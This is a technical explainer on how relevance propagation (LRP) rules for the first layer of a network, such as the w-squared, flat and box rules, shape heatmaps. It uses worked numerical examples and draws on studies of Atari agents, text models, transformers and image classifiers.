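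Units hardly matter for photographs. The standard deviations used to normalise ImageNet's colour channels range only from 0.224 to 0.229, so switching between normalised values and plain intensities changes the relative shares of two channels by less than 5%. The problem mainly affects tables that mix quantities such as ages, incomes and blood pressures.

Software may not apply the rule to such tables by default. RelevancePropagation.jl's *API Reference*, the manual for a Julia LRP library, describes the w-squared rule as common on the first layer when values are unbounded, but none of the library's five ready-made combinations of rules includes it. The combinations that have a special first-layer rule apply that rule only to convolutional layers. A network for tabular data usually starts with a fully connected layer, which keeps the epsilon rule unless the user assigns another.

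### Black backgrounds in Atari games

The best-known use of the w-squared rule involves images, whose pixel values are bounded. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied networks that had learned to play the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball. The network takes the last four frames of the game in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. It predicts the long-term reward for each possible action, and LRP explains the action with the highest prediction.

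Most of the screen in these games is black. In the upper layers, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately, and set it to keep only the positive ones. In the first layer, this rule would have given the black background no relevance, so they used the w-squared rule there so that every pixel could receive some. They then summed each pixel's relevance over the four frames and enlarged the result to the size of the game screen.

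Early in a game of Breakout, the relevance is almost entirely on the ball. The agent later digs a tunnel through the wall of bricks and tries to keep the ball above the wall, where points accumulate quickly. From then on, relevance stays spread over the area above the wall even while the ball is below it. A rule that multiplies by the pixel value could not have assigned relevance to the empty parts of that area.

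The w-squared rule also makes this cloud harder to interpret. In a completely black window, every product of pixel and weight is zero, so a neuron's sum is just its bias. Only neurons with a positive bias are on, and any relevance they pass down goes to pixels that contributed nothing to the sum. This is reasonable for a neuron with negative weights, because a ball entering the window would turn it off, so the emptiness matters. But a neuron with positive weights would stay on whatever entered the window, because no pixel can be darker than black. The w-squared rule assigns relevance to the black pixels in both cases. The box rule with bounds of 0 and 1 would do so only where weights are negative, which makes it better justified for these frames.

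The filters also cover all four frames at once, so their weights fix how much of a neuron's relevance goes to each frame. If a moving ball activates the neuron, the split doesn't show which of the ball's positions counted most, or separate the ball from the black pixels beside it in the same window. The ball's location in the heatmap comes mainly from which neurons receive relevance from the layers above and from how those neurons' windows overlap.

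That blurring affects one of the study's measurements. Lapuschkin and colleagues tracked the relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel over six training runs by dividing the average relevance of each object's pixels by the average for the whole frame. Relevance that spills from a small ball onto its black surroundings lowers the ball's ratio, so comparisons over time are more reliable than comparisons between objects of different sizes. The broadest findings don't depend on such details. For example, the pinball agent steers the ball by nudging the table and never uses the flippers, which are blank in its heatmaps.

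Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) used the w-squared rule in the first layer in all the experiments in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The experiments covered four Atari games, a custom version of Pong, and a simulated human body that moves by activating muscles. The simulated body receives images and proprioception (information about its own posture and movement). Some of these inputs can be negative, so the rule is closer to its intended use here.

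Beylier and colleagues summed relevance over whole objects or sensory channels, then averaged the totals over 50 inputs. Summing removes much of the first-layer rule's influence. If vision and proprioception enter through separate first layers, the layers above already determine each channel's total relevance. If they share a first layer, the units used for the body measurements would affect the result.

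They also repeated their key results with other methods, including one that blurs a small area of the image and measures how much the last hidden layer changes. The blurring method doesn't use a propagation rule, so agreement with it is better evidence than any heatmap made with the w-squared rule alone.

### Neighbouring words in a convolution

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The values are unbounded and can be positive or negative, and a zero in one coordinate has no particular meaning. Whether the w-squared rule suits embeddings depends on the next layer, although these properties make them seem like ideal inputs for it.

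Some text classifiers start with a convolution that combines neighbouring words. Suppose a filter covers two words, each with a two-number embedding, and has weights (2, −1) for the left word, (1, 3) for the right word and no bias. The squared weights add up to 5 for the left word and 10 for the right, so the left word always gets a third of the relevance and the right word gets two thirds.

Let the embeddings be (1.5, −1) for "not", (0.1, 0.1) for "the" and (0.5, 1) for "good". If the neuron's relevance equals its output, the two rules give:

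| Words in the window | Neuron's relevance | z-rule | w-squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 7.5 | 4.0 and 3.5 | 2.5 and 5.0 |
| the good | 3.6 | 0.1 and 3.5 | 1.2 and 2.4 |

The word "the" adds only 0.1 to the neuron's sum but gets 1.2 under the w-squared rule. Any other word in its place would also get a third of the relevance, because the filter's weights alone determine each position's share. This is a serious defect for a reader who wants to know which word mattered.

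The layers above still determine which windows receive relevance. Many such classifiers keep only the highest value that each filter reaches anywhere in the sentence, and LRP can then send all of the filter's relevance back to that one window. The explanation would correctly pick out a phrase but divide its relevance in proportions that don't depend on which words it contains. The z-rule takes the words into account, but it uses the zero vector as a reference.

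Propagation should also stop at the embeddings. Mathematically, the embedding lookup is a linear layer with one input for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the word that is present and 0 for all the others. Applying the w-squared rule to this layer would spread relevance over the entire vocabulary, including words not in the sentence. The z-rule would pass all the relevance to the word that is present, but adding up the relevance over that word's embedding gives the same answer without the extra step.

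### Why the choice doesn't change a token's total

Transformers combine information from different tokens through attention, but their linear layers process each token separately, with the same weights for every token. A neuron in such a layer receives only one token's vector, so it can pass relevance only to that token.

The token's total therefore doesn't depend on the rule. If $R_{tj}$ is the relevance of neuron j at token t, then adding up the shares over the token's vector gives:

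$$\sum_i R_{ti} = \sum_j R_{tj} \sum_i \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} = \sum_j R_{tj}$$

The fractions add up to one for every neuron, whatever q is. If the three numbers in the running example are a single token's embedding, the z-rule splits the token's relevance into (0, 0.5, 1) and the w-squared rule splits it into (1.0, 0.25, 0.25), but the total is 1.5 either way. The choice of rule matters only for comparing coordinates within the vector, and individual coordinates of an embedding rarely have a meaning a reader could use.

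Image transformers similarly cut a picture into square patches and turn each patch into a token with one linear layer. A common design uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens, each computed from 768 input values. Every conservative rule gives a patch the same total relevance, so a heatmap with one value per patch doesn't need a special first-layer rule. A heatmap with one value per pixel can use the box rule, since pixel values are bounded.

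The equality fails when relevance is lost. Biases and the epsilon constant can absorb different amounts under different rules, and the z-rule cannot distribute relevance over a vector of zeros because every contribution is zero.

A token's total relevance also depends on how the values in its vector are added up. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) sums only the positive values in each vector. Suppose the running example's neuron receives the vector (0.25, 1, 1). The z-rule gives its coordinates −0.5, 1 and 1, so the plain sum is 1.5 but the positive values add up to 2. The w-squared rule gives no negative values here, so its total is 1.5 either way. When only positive values are summed, the choice of rule for dividing relevance within a vector can therefore change the ranking of whole tokens.

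### What transformer studies do at the embedding

Researchers who apply LRP to transformers rarely use the w-squared rule at the embedding. Much of the later work builds on *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024). By default, *AttnLRP* applies the epsilon rule, which is the z-rule with a stabilised denominator, to every linear layer. For image transformers it uses the gamma rule, a variant that gives extra weight to positive connections, because the epsilon rule produced noisy heatmaps.

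Their tests show how much the choice of rule in linear layers can matter. They replaced image patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. A larger area is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. An earlier version of LRP for transformers scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule. AttnLRP, which also changes how relevance passes through attention, scored 6.19 with the gamma rule. The gamma rule was applied to linear layers throughout the network, so these scores don't isolate the effect of changing the rule in the first layer.

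One reason to avoid the w-squared rule for transformer embeddings is that it affects only part of their relevance. A transformer block adds its input to the output of its attention layer, so some of an embedding's relevance bypasses the linear layers, and no first-layer rule can affect it.

The w-squared rule can also give relevance to a value of zero. Achtibat and colleagues warn that this can make the next step of the backward pass unstable, because the epsilon rule then divides by a number close to zero. The problem doesn't arise when the value is a pixel and the pass ends there. But in many transformers, the vector that enters the first block is the sum of the token's embedding and a vector that encodes its position, so dividing the relevance between the two takes another step.

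Bakish and colleagues divide relevance between these two vectors. They show that conservation fails if an explanation leaves out the position's part, and in some of their tests the position's relevance alone gave better explanations than standard methods. For each coordinate with an embedding value E, a position value P and relevance R, they use the epsilon rule:

$$R_P = P\,\frac{R}{P + E + \epsilon}$$

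Suppose E is 0.5 and P is −0.499, so the sum is 0.001. The w-squared rule in the layer above could give this coordinate a relevance of 0.25. With a negligible epsilon, the formula splits that into 125 for the embedding and −124.75 for the position. The epsilon rule in the layer above would first multiply by the sum, 0.001, which usually keeps the relevance small enough to divide safely.

Applying the w-squared rule to the addition would avoid the explosion, since both vectors have a weight of 1 in the sum. But it would always divide the relevance equally between word and position, even when one value is a hundred times the other.

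Several studies from 2026 keep to the epsilon rule or don't need a first-layer rule. *CRANE* (2026) scores neurons inside multilingual language models to find those that matter for a particular language, so it doesn't need to propagate relevance back to the input. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to get one score per token and leaves out the bias terms.

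*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies LRP to transformers that forecast numerical series, where a reader may well care about the individual inputs. It computes relevance as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, so an exactly average reading in a standardised series receives no relevance because its value is zero.

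## Using the flat rule for coarse region maps

The flat rule ignores both the input values and the weights. It divides each first-layer neuron's relevance equally among all the inputs that feed the neuron:

$$q_{ij} = 1, \qquad R_i = \sum_{j \text{ fed by } i} \frac{R_j}{n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of inputs that feed neuron $j$. In the running example, the relevance of 1.5 splits into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Any other picture or weights that gave the neuron the same relevance would produce the same split.

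The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. The denominator is the number of inputs, so it is never zero and the rule needs no epsilon. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) points out that shifting the inputs doesn't affect how the rule divides relevance. Changing their units doesn't either. But because the shares are equal, they don't show which of a neuron's input pixels mattered. The rule is informative only when different neurons receive different parts of the input, as in a convolutional layer.

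### A moving average of first-layer relevance

For example, a convolutional layer might have three-pixel windows and a stride of one over a row of six pixels. If the neurons centred on those pixels have relevances of 0, 0, 6, 3, 0 and 0, the flat rule gives the pixels 0, 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, which keeps the total at 9. Each pixel lies in three windows and receives a third of the relevance of each window's neuron, so its relevance is the average over the three neurons.

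If the first layer uses three-by-three windows, each pixel away from the border gets the average relevance of nine neighbouring positions. The flat rule treats all the filters at each position alike, so a program can add up their relevance and blur the resulting map with a three-by-three moving average, without reading the first layer's weights.

In a colour image, each of these windows has 27 inputs, and each input gets 1/27 of the neuron's relevance. The red, green and blue values of a pixel always receive equal amounts, so the heatmaps for the three channels are identical. If a network recognises tomatoes by their redness, a third of the relevance still goes to the blue channel. Most heatmaps show the sum of the channels, so this matters mainly to people who want to study colour.

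Averaging can also hide conflicting evidence. If two neighbouring neurons in the row have relevances of 6 and −6 and the others have none, the two pixels at their centres get zero. Only the pixels on either side receive nonzero relevance, 2 and −2.

At the image border, the result depends on how the software counts inputs. tdhook, a Python library whose LRP code builds on Zennit, counts them by passing an image of ones through the layer, as it does for the w-squared rule, but it sets all the layer's weights to one and its bias to zero. A three-by-three window at the corner of a colour image then has 12 inputs instead of 27, because the padding doesn't count. The flat rule in Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* also sets the weights to one and the bias to zero.

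Zennit describes its flat rule as the w-squared rule with all parameters set to one, and has an option to set chosen parameters to zero. A bias left at one acts as a 28th input in the colour example and absorbs 3.6% of the relevance. Setting the bias to zero makes conservation exact.

### From image descriptors to a cut-off layer

The equal split began as a workaround. Many older image classifiers first computed local descriptors, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a small region of the image. They compared these descriptors with a vocabulary of typical ones, called visual words, and compiled statistics for the whole image. A support vector machine then used these statistics to classify the image.

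In their 2015 paper, Bach and colleagues traced relevance back through these steps to the descriptors. A descriptor compresses its region, so they generally could not tell which pixels were responsible for its values, and they gave every pixel in the region an equal share. If a descriptor covers 16 by 16 pixels, each pixel gets 1/256 of the descriptor's relevance. A pixel covered by several descriptors gets the sum of its shares.

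Bach and colleagues also used an equal split one step earlier. A visual word that is missing from an image can still affect the decision, although no descriptor contributed to that word. They divided the word's relevance equally among all the image's descriptors, because it would otherwise have been lost.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, used this workaround deliberately by introducing a cut-off point for LRP. Relevance follows the usual rules above the cut-off, but below it is redistributed using only the size and position of each neuron's window. For a convolutional network, this is the same as applying the flat rule in every layer below the cut-off.

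They could also move the cut-off closer to the pixels for the older classifiers. Their example used SIFT descriptors, which divide a region into a four-by-four grid of cells and record how strongly the brightness changes in eight directions in each cell. They computed the relevance of each of the 128 numbers, added up the eight for each cell, and spread the total over only that cell's pixels. This made the resolution 16 times finer.

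### What the coarse and fine maps revealed

The 2016 study compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. One was CaffeNet, a convolutional network. The other used Fisher vectors, which describe how an image's descriptors deviate from a statistical model of typical descriptors. The network was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 72.1% against 60.0%. For each classifier, the researchers made a coarse heatmap with a cut-off and a fine one without it.

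The coarse maps showed which part of an object the classifiers relied on. For most classes, the two classifiers used similar regions, such as the lower half of a car or the face of a dog. The fine maps showed what they responded to within those regions. In a picture of a chair, the fine map showed that the Fisher vector classifier used mostly the structure of the chair itself, which was hard to tell from the coarse map.

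In a picture of a dog in snow, the Fisher vector classifier responded to the dog's eyes, but also to black pebbles that looked like eyes. The network responded to an arrangement resembling a dog's face, with a nose below the eyes. But the network also used questionable cues, such as chandeliers as evidence for chairs in living rooms.

All of this evidence comes from looking at selected heatmaps. The researchers did not measure how well either kind located objects. The two classifiers also needed different propagation rules, the alpha-beta rule for the network and the epsilon rule for the Fisher vectors. The researchers chose the constant for one step of the epsilon rule by looking at the heatmaps. Some of the visible difference between the models may therefore come from the rules.

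Lapuschkin and colleagues provide stronger evidence that coarse maps are useful. They also studied a Fisher vector classifier on this dataset, and they list the flat rule as the method for its descriptors. In some pictures of horses, most of the relevance was in the lower left corner, on a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Removing it weakened the classifier's decision considerably, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

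The coarse map was enough here because the tag was far from the horse. A tag on the saddle would have been much harder to spot. The map suggested where to look, but the edited pictures established what the classifier depended on.

### Choosing the cut-off layer

Each additional flat layer blurs the map further. Suppose one neuron at the cut-off has all the relevance, and every layer below it has three-pixel windows and a stride of one. Along one dimension, the pixels receive these fractions:

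- one flat layer: 1, 1, 1 (divided by 3)
- two flat layers: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 (divided by 9)
- three flat layers: 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 (divided by 27)

The patch grows two pixels wider with each layer, but most of the relevance stays near the middle. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) derives the same pattern for the influence of pixels on a neuron. With many layers, the distribution approaches a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) compares this spreading to diffusion. For three-pixel windows, the standard deviation after k flat layers is √(2k/3) pixels, or 0.8 for one layer and 1.4 for three.

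Pooling layers make the blur grow much faster. A layer that merges two-by-two blocks of neurons doubles the distance between neighbouring neurons, measured in pixels, so every layer above it blurs twice as far. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers with three-by-three windows and five such pooling layers. If relevance spreads evenly through the pooling layers as well, one neuron at the cut-off produces a patch of the following size:

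| Highest flat layer in VGG-16 | Width of the patch (pixels) | Standard deviation (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| first convolution | 3 | 0.8 |
| third convolution | 10 | 2.1 |
| second pooling | 16 | 2.8 |
| third pooling | 44 | 6.6 |
| fourth pooling | 100 | 13.7 |
| fifth pooling | 212 | 27.6 |

Two equally strong bell-shaped spots merge into a single peak if they are less than about two standard deviations apart. With a cut-off at the third pooling layer, the map can separate spots at least about 13 pixels apart. At the fifth, the limit is about 55 pixels, a quarter of the width of a 224-pixel image.

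The number of flat layers is a poor guide to blur when comparing networks. CaffeNet's first layer has windows of 11 by 11 pixels, so making that one layer flat gives a blur with a standard deviation of 3.2 pixels, more than VGG-16 has with three flat convolutions. CaffeNet's windows are also four pixels apart, so some pixels lie in more windows than others, which can leave a faint grid in the heatmap.

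Kohlbrenner and colleagues illustrate the range of choices with a photograph of a cat and a dog. When no layers in VGG-16 use the flat rule, the heatmap for "tiger cat" highlights the fur pattern. When all convolutional and pooling layers use it, the heatmap shows only the general area of the cat. This second heatmap closely resembles one from Class Activation Mapping, a method that enlarges a coarse map from the last convolutional layer to the size of the image, but the LRP version can also show negative relevance.

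A sensible way to choose the cut-off is to decide how far apart two features must be for the map to separate them, then take the highest layer that still allows it. Trying several cut-offs takes little extra computation because the relevance at a given layer doesn't depend on the rules used below it. A program can run LRP once with the usual rules, save the relevance at every layer, and apply the flat rule downwards from each candidate. Bach and colleagues suggest using two maps together in medicine, a coarse one to locate malignant tissue and a fine one to check what the classifier responded to there.

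Most researchers apply the flat rule only to the first layer. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) calls this established practice and describes the loss of fidelity as minimal. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured its effect on how well heatmaps locate objects. They calculated the fraction of positive relevance inside each object's bounding box and adjusted it for the size of the box, so that a uniform heatmap scores 1 and higher scores are better.

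On PASCAL VOC 2007 with CaffeNet, the effect of using the flat rule in the first layer depended on the alpha-beta rule used in the convolutional layers. When the alpha-beta rule kept only positive contributions, the flat rule lowered the score slightly, from 2.664 to 2.598. When it also subtracted negative contributions, the flat rule raised the score from 2.475 to 2.716, the best result for that dataset, probably because the subtraction gives neighbouring pixels opposite signs, which the moving average smooths out. On ImageNet with VGG-16, the flat rule did not change the positive-only version's score of 1.704. These results support using the flat rule to reduce noise, but not as a general improvement.

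### Fully connected layers and image patches

The flat rule fails in a fully connected first layer, where every neuron receives every input. If a network for handwritten digits connects each first-layer neuron to all 784 pixels, each pixel gets 1/784 of the total relevance whatever the digit, and the heatmap is a uniform grey square. This heatmap satisfies conservation, but it is the same as one of the deliberately useless explanations that Montavon and colleagues constructed. Bach and colleagues suggest the w-squared rule for such layers.

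The flat rule has the same problem with tabular data. In a medical model with ten inputs, it would assign a tenth of the relevance to each, whether or not the patient's blood pressure was dangerously high.

The cut-off must also be at a layer whose neurons still correspond to particular places in the image. If it is above a fully connected layer, the flat rule divides the relevance equally among all the positions in the layer below, and the differences between regions disappear.

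The first layer of a vision transformer preserves spatial location, but its patches don't overlap. The flat rule gives all the inputs in a patch the same relevance, so the heatmap consists of uniform squares, with no moving average to smooth the boundaries between them. A square can't show whether the relevant object fills the patch or occupies one corner, but a reader won't mistake the squares for fine detail.

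Some transformers merge patches in their deeper layers. Swin, for example, starts with patches of four by four pixels and repeatedly combines two-by-two groups of neighbours. After three mergers, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the flat rule were applied to the mergers too, all the patches in each group would receive equal relevance.

*HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for such transformers, therefore uses the z-plus rule to pass relevance through the mergers, though in practice it uses a variant of the gamma rule. Suppose four patches make positive contributions of 6, 1, 1 and 0 to a neuron with a relevance of 8. The z-plus rule gives them 6, 1, 1 and 0, while the flat rule would give each of them 2, even though the first patch supplied most of the signal.

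### Inputs with zero weight

The flat rule gives a share of the relevance even to an input whose weight is zero, although that input has no effect on the neuron. If a fourth pixel with zero weight is added to the running example, the neuron's output stays at 1.5. The z-rule, box rule and w-squared rule all give the new pixel no relevance. The flat rule gives it 0.375, and the shares of the other three pixels fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

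The flat rule conflicts with a common requirement for explanations: if a model's output does not depend on a feature, that feature must receive a score of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this requirement as an axiom under two names, "dummy" for methods from game theory and "Sensitivity-(b)" for methods based on gradients.

The flat rule assigns relevance to pixels that a filter doesn't use, but this usually does little harm in an ordinary photograph. If a filter uses only the centre of its three-by-three window, eight ninths of its relevance goes to the surrounding pixels. Other filters probably use those pixels, and the visible result is a slight blur.

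The flat rule causes a more serious problem when the network ignores a channel. Suppose a satellite image has red, green, blue and infrared channels, and training has left all the first-layer weights for infrared at zero. The flat rule still assigns a quarter of the relevance to infrared in every image, so someone who added up relevance by channel would wrongly conclude that the network relies on infrared as much as on red.

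Zero weights are a problem because equal shares require each input to lower the neuron's sum by the same amount on the way to the root. In the general formula for search directions, this means $v_i = 1/w_{ij}$. In the original three-pixel example, this direction leads to the root (0.25, 0, 0.5), which is a valid picture. If a pixel had a weight of 0.01, however, its value would have to change by 50 to lower the sum by 0.5, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1. If its weight were zero, no change in its value would lower the sum.

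## Why heatmaps show edges, textures or uniform blobs

Switching the first-layer rule can change the look of a heatmap a good deal, but it moves the relevance only a short distance. The rule divides each first-layer neuron's relevance among the pixels in that neuron's window, so a different rule can only move relevance within a window. Pixels in the same window are at most 2 apart along each axis for a 3 by 3 filter, and at most 10 apart for an 11 by 11 filter. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, that is about 1% or 4% of the width. If a heatmap highlights a dog and not the sofa behind it, the difference comes from how relevance was distributed in the layers above.

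The choice of first-layer rule can change an object's total relevance only through windows that cross the object's outline, because a window entirely inside the object leaves all its relevance there under any conservative rule. For an object of 100 by 100 pixels and 3 by 3 windows with a stride of one, 9,604 of the 10,404 windows that overlap the object lie entirely inside it, so the rule can affect the total only through the other 800.

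The z-rule is a partial exception because, when its denominator is close to zero, a few pixels can receive values large enough to make the rest of the map look faint. A fully connected first layer is a complete exception because each neuron's window is the whole image, so the rule can put relevance anywhere.

Much of the edge-like look of heatmaps comes from the first-layer neurons in image classifiers, many of which respond to edges, fine stripes or patches of colour. When the layers above use the z-plus rule, a first-layer neuron's relevance is its output multiplied by a factor from those layers, so a neuron that outputs zero gets no relevance. Edge-detecting neurons output zero over a plain surface, so a smooth object tends to appear as an outline and a furry one as a texture, whichever rule the first layer uses. Uniform blobs appear when this detail is lost, for example because several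 layers use the flat rule or the first layer cuts the image into patches.

### What each rule draws inside a window

Under the z-rule, the pixel's value is a common factor in everything the pixel receives:

$$R_i = x_i \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the weighted sum of neuron j. The heatmap is the image multiplied, pixel by pixel, by a second map, so it shows the brightness of the image and is zero wherever the input is zero. With normalised ImageNet inputs, zero is the average colour, so very dark and very bright areas stand out while the mid-tones fade.

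The box rule replaces $x_i$ with the pixel's distance from its lower or upper bound, and the w-squared and flat rules have no factor for the pixel's value.

A row of six pixels shows what this does to an edge. The three on the left are black (0) and the three on the right are light grey (0.6). A filter with weights (−1, 0, 1) and a stride of one responds to a change from dark to bright, so only two neurons fire, those covering pixels 2 to 4 and pixels 3 to 5. In this example, each has a relevance of 1. The table compares the result with that of the running example, in which one neuron with a relevance of 1.5 takes a black, a grey and a white pixel as input.

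| Rule | Running example: black, grey, white | Row with an edge: pixels 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| z, with 0.5 subtracted from every pixel | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.83, 0.83, 0.17, 0.17, 0 |
| z-plus | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| box, bounds 0 and 1 | 0.857, 0.214, 0.429 | 0, 0.625, 0.625, 0.375, 0.375, 0 |
| w-squared | 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| flat | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |

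The z-rule puts relevance on the bright side of the edge, but changing the pixel coding moves most of it to the dark side. The box rule marks both sides. It gives the black side more because black is as far as possible from white, the value that would suppress this filter most on that side, whereas light grey is only 0.6 above black, the corresponding value on the other side. The w-squared rule gives both sides equal relevance, whatever their shades. The flat rule gives more relevance to the two pixels that touch the edge, only because both windows contain them.

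The w-squared rule spreads relevance across the input pixels in proportion to the filter's squared weights. For the filter (−1, 0, 1), all the relevance goes to the ends of the window, so it spreads with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, compared with 0.8 pixels under the flat rule. For the filter (−1, 2, −1), most of the relevance goes to the middle, and the spread is only 0.6 pixels. The w-squared rule can therefore blur more or less than the flat rule, depending on the filters the network has learned.

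Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, describe the w-squared rule for a single neuron as sensitivity (the squared weight) times saliency (how strongly the neuron fires).

### A shift that empties the shapes

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) give an example of a zero-coded area in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. They trained a convolutional network on 450,000 images of 65 by 65 pixels, each containing circular and square frames. Frame pixels had a value of 1 and all others a value of 0. The network had to decide which kind of frame covered more area, and was right for slightly more than 99% of the test images.

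They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, making the frames 0 and the background −1, and corrected the first-layer biases so that every prediction stayed the same. Most of the LRP variants now marked only the perimeters of the frames. A neuron that detects part of a frame could no longer give relevance to the frame, and it can only give relevance to pixels in its window, so its relevance went to the nearest background pixels there. A new network trained on the shifted images gave very similar maps. The shift did not change the map from the variant with a flat rule in the first layer.

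This study also comes close to isolating the effect of the lowest-layer rule. Two of its LRP variants use the z-rule in the fully connected layers and a positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, but one of them uses the flat rule in the lowest layer or layers. Because the frames determine the correct answer, Mamalakis and colleagues could compare each heatmap with a known solution. In the original coding, the correlation between the two was 0.8 to 0.9 without the flat rule and about 0.7 with it.

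That difference overstates the flat rule's weakness. The known solution used a blank image as its reference, so background pixels had zero relevance by definition. A rule that gives no relevance to zero-valued pixels meets this condition automatically, while the flat rule loses accuracy wherever it spreads relevance past the outline of a frame. After the shift, only the variant without the flat rule missed the frames.

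### Digits beside a distractor

Montavon and colleagues made a cleaner comparison of first-layer rules, which is also one of the oldest. They placed a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9 in a 28 by 56 pixel image, with pixel values from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. They trained a network with 400 hidden neurons to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise.

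The output is the unweighted sum of the hidden neurons, so each neuron's relevance is its own output. The w-squared and box heatmaps therefore start from identical relevance and differ only in the first-layer rule. Every hidden neuron also takes all 1,568 pixels as input, so the rule has as much influence as it can have and could even have put relevance on the distractor.

The comparison included two methods that treat the network as a single function: sensitivity analysis and nearest-root Taylor decomposition, which makes one expansion for the whole network, around the nearest image that brings the output below a tenth of its original value. All four methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but the heatmaps looked different:

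| Method | Appearance of the heatmaps |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Uneven and incomplete, with considerable relevance at the empty border of the image |
| Nearest-root Taylor | Selective, but still incomplete |
| w-squared rule | Similar to nearest-root Taylor, but blurred and not fully aligned with the digit |
| Box rule | Also blurred, but complete and well aligned |

Nearest-root Taylor also lost a large part of the total relevance, while the two LRP rules conserved it. The box rule spread relevance over more pixels than nearest-root Taylor did and produced fewer extreme values.

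The difference in alignment comes from the formulas. The box rule gives relevance to a black pixel, which is at its lower bound, only through negative weights, and to a white pixel, which is at its upper bound, only through positive weights. Each neuron's relevance pattern therefore changes abruptly at the edge of a pen stroke. Under the w-squared rule, each neuron's pattern is fixed, so the heatmap can follow the digit only through the mix of active neurons.

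The evidence for "complete" and "aligned" is the visual judgement of example heatmaps by the researchers who invented both rules. A heatmap that covers the whole digit also matches what a person sees, but the network may have used something else, such as half of the outline of a "0".

They repeated the experiment with a deeper network that had a second layer of 400 neurons. The heatmaps from sensitivity analysis and standard Taylor decomposition became noisy, while the LRP heatmaps changed little. LRP used only the box rule in this network's first layer, so its heatmaps add nothing to the comparison with the w-squared rule.

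### Photographs and the edge of a volcano

Montavon and colleagues next explained two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, with the box rule in the first layer and the z-plus rule in all the others. The box-rule heatmaps covered whole objects, while sensitivity analysis put most of its relevance on a few pixels. They highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matchsticks and a motorcycle's wheels. In pictures of two frogs or two stupas, they highlighted both. They assigned little relevance to the wood grain behind the matches or the grass behind the motorcycle.

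The first-layer rule explains almost none of this. CaffeNet's first-layer windows are 11 by 11 pixels, so no first-layer rule could have moved relevance from the grass to a wheel 50 pixels away. The rule explains almost none of the failures either. A significant amount of relevance went to the background in a picture of overlapping sheep on a background of the same colour, and in one of a scooter on a busy street, and it would have stayed there under another first-layer rule.

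The box rule's own contribution is visible only close up. The whole heatmap for a photograph of a volcano shows the familiar outline, while an enlarged part shows relevance on both sides of the edge between the mountain and the sky. The researchers point out that a network needs both sides to detect an edge. This supports the box rule over the z-rule, which can lose one side if that side is coded as zero. It doesn't support the box rule over the w-squared or flat rules, which also mark both sides.

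### The grid that strides leave behind

The enlargement of the volcano also shows a regular pattern that differs between the two networks. CaffeNet's first layer has a stride of 4 and GoogleNet's has a stride of 2. The pattern would appear even if every window had the same relevance.

In CaffeNet, the windows are 11 pixels wide and a new one starts every 4 pixels. Along one axis, pixels 8, 9 and 10 each lie in three windows, the ones that start at pixels 0, 4 and 8. Pixel 11 lies in only two, because the first window has ended. The counts then repeat as 3, 3, 3, 2 across the image. In two dimensions they multiply, so each block of 4 by 4 pixels contains three kinds of pixel:

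| Number of pixels in the block | Windows that contain each pixel | Relevance under the flat rule (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 1.19 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.53 |

The result is a grid of faint lines, one pixel wide and four pixels apart. The pixels where the lines cross are the weakest, with 44% of the relevance of a pixel between the lines. GoogleNet's windows are 7 pixels wide, so the number of windows containing each pixel alternates between 4 and 3 along one axis. Its weakest pixels get 56% of the relevance of its strongest, and the finer pattern is harder to see. The grid disappears when the window width is a multiple of the stride, because every pixel away from the border then lies in the same number of windows. VGG networks have 3 by 3 windows and a stride of one, so they don't have this grid.

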